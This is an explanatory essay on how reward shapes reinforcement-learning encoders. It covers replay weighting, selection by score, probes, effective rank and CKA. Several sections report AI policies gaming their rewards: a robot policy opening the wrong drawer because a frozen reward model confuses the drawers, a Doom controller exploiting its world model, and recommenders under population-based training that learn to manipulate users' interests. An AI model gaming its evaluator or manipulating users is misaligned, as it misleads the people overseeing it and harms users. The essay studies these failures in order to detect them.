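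An encoder learns little about the places the policy avoids. Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a study. Kitchen images differ only in a number $k$, which is 1 or $-1$ equally often in the kitchen and 0 in the study. Study images differ only in a number $s$, which is 1 or $-1$ equally often in the study and 0 in the kitchen. A linear autoencoder has to compress both numbers into one. If the robot spends a fraction $p$ of its time in the kitchen, $k$ has variance $p$ and $s$ has variance $1-p$, so the autoencoder keeps the number for the room where the robot spends more time.

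If the reward is in the kitchen and the robot spends 95% of its time there, the latent holds $k$ and every study image gets the same latent. The average reconstruction error is only 0.05, because the policy rarely leads the robot to the images that the encoder gets wrong. If the reward moved to the study, the latent would eventually hold the study's detail instead of $k$, even though no reward gradient ever reached the encoder. A latent with two numbers would hold both details, provided the robot sometimes visited the study. With only one number, the latent may keep omitting the study's detail, because a policy that can't tell study images apart has trouble learning to earn reward there.

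*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a rough illustration. It trained a separate variational autoencoder on the images collected by each of five agents. The reconstructions were sharp for two curiosity-driven agents and blurry for a DQN agent, which learns values from reward as Mnih and colleagues' Atari agent did. The paper treats this as a measure of how well each agent encodes its environment. But the autoencoders had no access to the agents' internal features, so the comparison reflects the images each agent collected more than how well the agent encodes them. The paper also judged the reconstructions by eye.

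The experiments of Keller and colleagues are better evidence, because their stop-gradients meant that an intrinsic reward could affect the world model during exploration only through the experience the agent collected. The choice of reward still mattered a great deal. In Craftax, pretraining gave no benefit for many of the entropy and competency rewards. Even among curiosity rewards, the average gain across nine settings ranged from 0.8% to 23.8%.

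### Replay and attention

Reward can also change how often the encoder trains on images the agent has already collected. Stooke and colleagues did this on purpose in the maze task, where the agent rarely sees the goal early in training. They drew each stored observation for their contrastive loss with probability

$$p \propto 1 + R_{\text{abs}}, \qquad R_{\text{abs}} = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^t |r_t|$$

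where the sum runs over the rewards that followed the observation. Reaching the goal pays 10 and nothing else pays anything. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an observation ten steps before the goal has $R_{\text{abs}} \approx 9.0$ and a weight of about 10, while one with no reward after it has a weight of 1. If 5% of the stored observations had the higher weight, they would make up about 35% of the encoder's training data.

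The detached encoder did slightly worse than end-to-end training in this task when sampling was uniform. Weighted sampling improved its performance, bringing it close to that of an agent that trained its encoder on both the contrastive loss and reward. Stooke and colleagues could skew the sample without correcting for it because the encoder only extracts features. A value estimate trained on the same sample could be inaccurate because the skew changes how often reward appears.

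Byrnes suggests that reward shapes human vision in a similar way. In a reply to a commenter, he proposed that the frontal lobe learns from reward where to move the eyes and direct attention. The visual areas still learn by prediction, but they develop a richer set of patterns for things that carry valuable information. On this account, a mushroom picker would become good at telling species apart from looking at so many mushrooms, without their visual system using reward to learn which species is which. An artificial agent has equivalents of both eye movement and attention. It can move a camera to change the data it receives, and it can use a higher learning rate for one image, which has roughly the same effect as replaying that image more often.

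### Selection by task score

Researchers usually choose an encoder's settings by how well the agent performs. Stooke and colleagues shifted each Atari image with probability 0.1 instead of 1 because constant shifting hurt the agent in one game, Gravitar. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) chose learning rates by task score and saved each encoder as soon as its agent could reliably reach the goal.

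Picking the best of 16 settings by reward conveys at most 4 bits of information about reward, whereas a gradient specifies a separate change to every weight at every step. Selection becomes much stronger when a program repeats it and copies weights as well as settings, as in population-based training. This method trains many learners in parallel, regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and then randomly varies the copied settings.

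Krueger and colleagues showed that this outer loop can find strategies that the learners' own gradients don't lead to. In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is normally 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first one exactly 0 on the next step. If both numbers normally have variance 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its error to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first.

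Ordinary gradient descent learned the honest prediction because its gradient measures only the present error, but large populations under population-based training often learned the manipulative one. In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that the outer loop of population-based training made recommenders more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. Rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own manipulation, largely prevented manipulation in the simple tests but did not work for the news service.

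### Do these routes reward false reports?

The influence of data, replay and attention on the encoder fits into one expression for its training loss:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(x_i;\theta)$$

Here $\ell$ is the label-free loss on image $x_i$, $\theta$ is the encoder's weights, and $w_i$ is how much that image counts. Reward can change $w_i$ but does not appear in $\ell$. When $w_i$ is low, the encoder can learn little about that image, as the kitchen robot's encoder learned little about the study. But making a C on a report card look like an A doesn't lower the loss on any image, so these routes don't directly produce wishful thinking.

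Replaying rewarding outcomes more often can bias the encoder when an image is ambiguous, even if the reward gradient is blocked. Suppose an encoder learns to predict, from a blurred glimpse of a report card, what a clear look will show. If half of all cards show an A, half show a C, and the glimpse fits both grades equally well, the right prediction is a 50% chance of an A. If replay draws the A cards ten times as often as the C cards, the loss is lowest at a prediction of 10/11, or 91%. The encoder then overestimates the chance of an A because its training sample contains too many A cards. A clear image would remove the bias. Weighting by absolute return, as Stooke and colleagues did, helps when bad outcomes have negative rewards, because large negative returns then count as much as large positive ones. It doesn't help when a bad outcome has a reward of 0.

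Selection can fail more seriously if the score comes from the agent's own perception. If the earlier report-card encoders had different values of the adjustable weight $b$, selecting on their own reported reward would copy the encoder with the highest $b$, the one most inclined to read a C as an A. A stop-gradient can't prevent this because no gradient is involved. Selecting on the real grades would work against a high $b$, because an agent that sees every card as good news has little reason to study.

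### Policies that find the encoder's mistakes

Blocking the gradient also doesn't correct errors the encoder already has. The policy still learns from reward, so if inputs that the encoder misreads bring more reward, the policy will learn to produce them.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CriticHack* with a frozen reward model, Robometer, which estimates from camera frames the probability that a robot has followed its instruction. They trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimate as the reward. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of whether the drawer was open. The table gives the share of attempts that opened the middle drawer and the share that failed by opening the one above it.

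| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer's weights never changed, so it had confused the drawers from the start, and the policy learned to exploit this error. Someone watching only the success rate would have thought training was going well. Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good, because most failed attempts barely moved anything and were easy to recognise. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. That fell to 54%, close to chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

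A simple formula explains why both outcomes grew. If training maximises reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, the share $p(c)$ of each outcome $c$ changes roughly as

$$p_{\text{new}}(c) \propto p(c)\,e^{r(c)/\beta}$$

where $r(c)$ is the outcome's average score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong drawers 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers, close to the 27% and 25% in the table. A wrong drawer doesn't have to score higher than a success to become more common. It only has to score higher than the attempts it replaces.

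This gives designers a test they can run before any training. They score the initial policy's attempts and check whether a known kind of mistake scores above the average of the attempts it competes with. The test was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted a problem, and stacks of the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements it predicted no problem, and such stacks disappeared. However, the test can find only mistakes that someone has thought to label.

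The last row of the table shows a repair. After each simulated attempt, this method puts every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place, renders the images again and scores them with Robometer. The initial policy's attempts on the wrong drawer then scored 0.19 on average, down from 0.61 and below the overall average of 0.27. This requires a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also worked on the real robot.

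Policies exploit world models in the same way. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) found that the controller in its Doom task had learned to move so that the imagined monsters never fired, or so that fireballs went out as they formed. The controller's training could not change the model. The table shows the effect of raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's predictions more random. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100.

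| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was almost unbeatable in the model but did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the model's errors too unreliable to exploit, but too much randomness made the task harder to learn.

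*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that this problem is hard to avoid. It defines a model as exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. When the policies considered include every small variation on some policy, any model that orders them differently from their real performance is exploitable, unless it scores them all the same. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out a milder version of the problem. The proofs cover models that predict what happens next, but an encoder that gives two different situations the same latent could cause similar reversals.

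Exploitation can also help to correct a model's errors, because it leads the policy to the states where the model is wrong. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) trained policies inside a learned model to make a humanoid robot pick up a box. Under one policy, the box teleported into the robot's grasp when its hand was in a lifting pose. Another policy pulled the box in from a distance without touching it. The researchers ran these policies on the real robot, where neither trick worked, and fine-tuned the model on the recordings. The exploits then disappeared from the model. A detached encoder that is still being trained could learn from such data automatically, whereas a frozen encoder can't.

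### Probes for known facts

The most direct test for distortion is to check what information a latent still contains. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) freezes an encoder and trains a linear classifier to predict each known variable of the game's state from the encoder's latents. The classifier's gradient doesn't reach the encoder, so its accuracy measures information the latents already contained.

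In a related test, Shelhamer and colleagues froze the features of encoders trained only on reward and trained new output layers on their label-free tasks. On most of these tasks, accuracy was more than 30% lower than when the whole network was trained on the task, which fits the idea that reward narrows features. Accuracy was lower still on images from the untrained policy, which suggests that the features also suited the images the trained policy produced. A stop-gradient would not have prevented this second effect.

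The probe's result therefore depends on the test images. In the two-room example, a probe tested on the robot's own images would be wrong only in the study, where the robot spends 5% of its time. Testing equally in both rooms would expose the gap. The result also depends on what the probe predicts. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used probes that predict reward or an expert's actions, and found that success at predicting reward correlated with agents' scores across nine Atari games. A reward probe helps in choosing an encoder for a task, but it would not detect that an encoder had lost all information except reward.

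A probe can miss wishful thinking entirely. At $b = 4$, the report-card encoder still gives slightly different outputs for an A and a C, so a newly trained probe could identify every grade correctly. A better test would be to train the probe before the policy starts learning, keep it fixed, and check whether it later mistakes bad news for good more often than the reverse. A fixed probe will make some errors anyway as the encoder keeps learning, but without a reward gradient there is no particular reason for those errors to skew towards good news.

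### Effective rank

Effective rank, the measure that fell in Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues' agents, can be computed without labels. It is most useful as a warning sign. According to the 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collapse to a very small rank reliably identifies agents that have failed to learn. Lyle and colleagues describe one agent, trained on a version of Pong with fewer rewards, that made no progress until its features recovered from a collapse.

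Above that level, rank is a poor predictor of an agent's score. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, trained agents on recorded Atari games. With one algorithm and a few learning rates, agents with higher rank scored higher. When the researchers added other models and a much wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Adding CURL's contrastive loss or changing the activation function could raise the rank without raising the score. Rank also fell to a minimum early in normal training, while agents were learning simple behaviours, so a drop does not always indicate damage.

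A low rank can be correct. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) points out that in a simple maze, an autoencoder needs only two features, the agent's coordinates, to reach a perfect loss. An encoder could also reach full rank by magnifying irrelevant features. Rank measures only how many directions the latents use, so an encoder that swapped A and C on every report card would have the same rank as an accurate one.

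### Comparing two encoders

If reward shapes an encoder, then training with a different reward should produce different latents. A common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) gives it as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds the two encoders' features for the same image, after subtracting each feature's average, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If each encoder has one feature, CKA is the square of their correlation. An encoder that kept only $k$ and one that kept only $s$ would have a CKA of 0 on images drawn equally from the kitchen and the study. The paper warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity of layers of different types.

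CKA can also overestimate similarity in the case that matters for wishful thinking. It ignores shifts and changes of scale, so the report-card encoders with $b = -1$ and $b = 4$ have a CKA of 1, the highest possible value, even though raising $b$ distorted the output.

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained DQN and PPO agents until both solved the same maze, then compared which positions each encoder represented similarly. The agents had the same architecture apart from their output layers. DQN gave similar features to positions that play equivalent roles in the maze, while PPO did so for positions where the same move is best. Only 5% of the pairs that share a best move also play equivalent roles, so overlap between the two groups doesn't explain PPO's result.

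The agents also gathered experience differently, which could have caused the difference in their features. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third agent that learns values like DQN but gathers experience like PPO. Its features resembled DQN's, so the learning objective was the more likely cause. In Atari, features from one game tended to help DQN learn another, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. Each of these results came from only three runs. The experiment varied the loss and not the reward, but it shows that two encoders can support equally good play while representing the task very differently.

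If two detached agents are trained with different rewards, their encoders may differ because a gradient is leaking or because the agents saw different images. To separate these causes, a researcher can record one set of images and train two copies of an encoder on it, with the same initial weights and image order but different rewards. If the encoder is fully detached and the sampling ignores reward, the final weights should match exactly. Any real difference means a gradient is leaking, for example from the value loss in DreamerV3, which is easy to overlook.

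### Reuse on a new task

The most practical test is to freeze the encoder and train a new policy on a different task. Wang and colleagues did this on an unusually large scale. They trained DQN agents to reach one goal in a small maze, most of them with an added loss such as reconstruction or ATC. They then froze the 150 resulting encoders and trained a new value network on each encoder for each of 173 goal positions, which gave 25,950 combinations.

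Many encoders with the standard ReLU activation function beat learning from scratch when the new goal was similar to the old one. On dissimilar goals, the same encoders did much worse than learning from scratch, and nearly as badly as a value network that read the raw pixels. One would expect this pattern if reward had narrowed the features, and tests on similar goals alone would not have revealed it.

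But reward may not be the main cause of poor transfer. Replacing ReLU with an activation function that makes most features zero improved transfer more than any added loss did. Encoders with that activation worked almost as well on distant goals as on near ones, even when trained on the value loss alone. The new value network also mattered, because no encoder beat learning from scratch when that network was linear. A failure to transfer can therefore come from the architecture or from the layers above the encoder. The study trained every encoder on the value loss, so it can't show how much blocking that loss's gradient would have helped.
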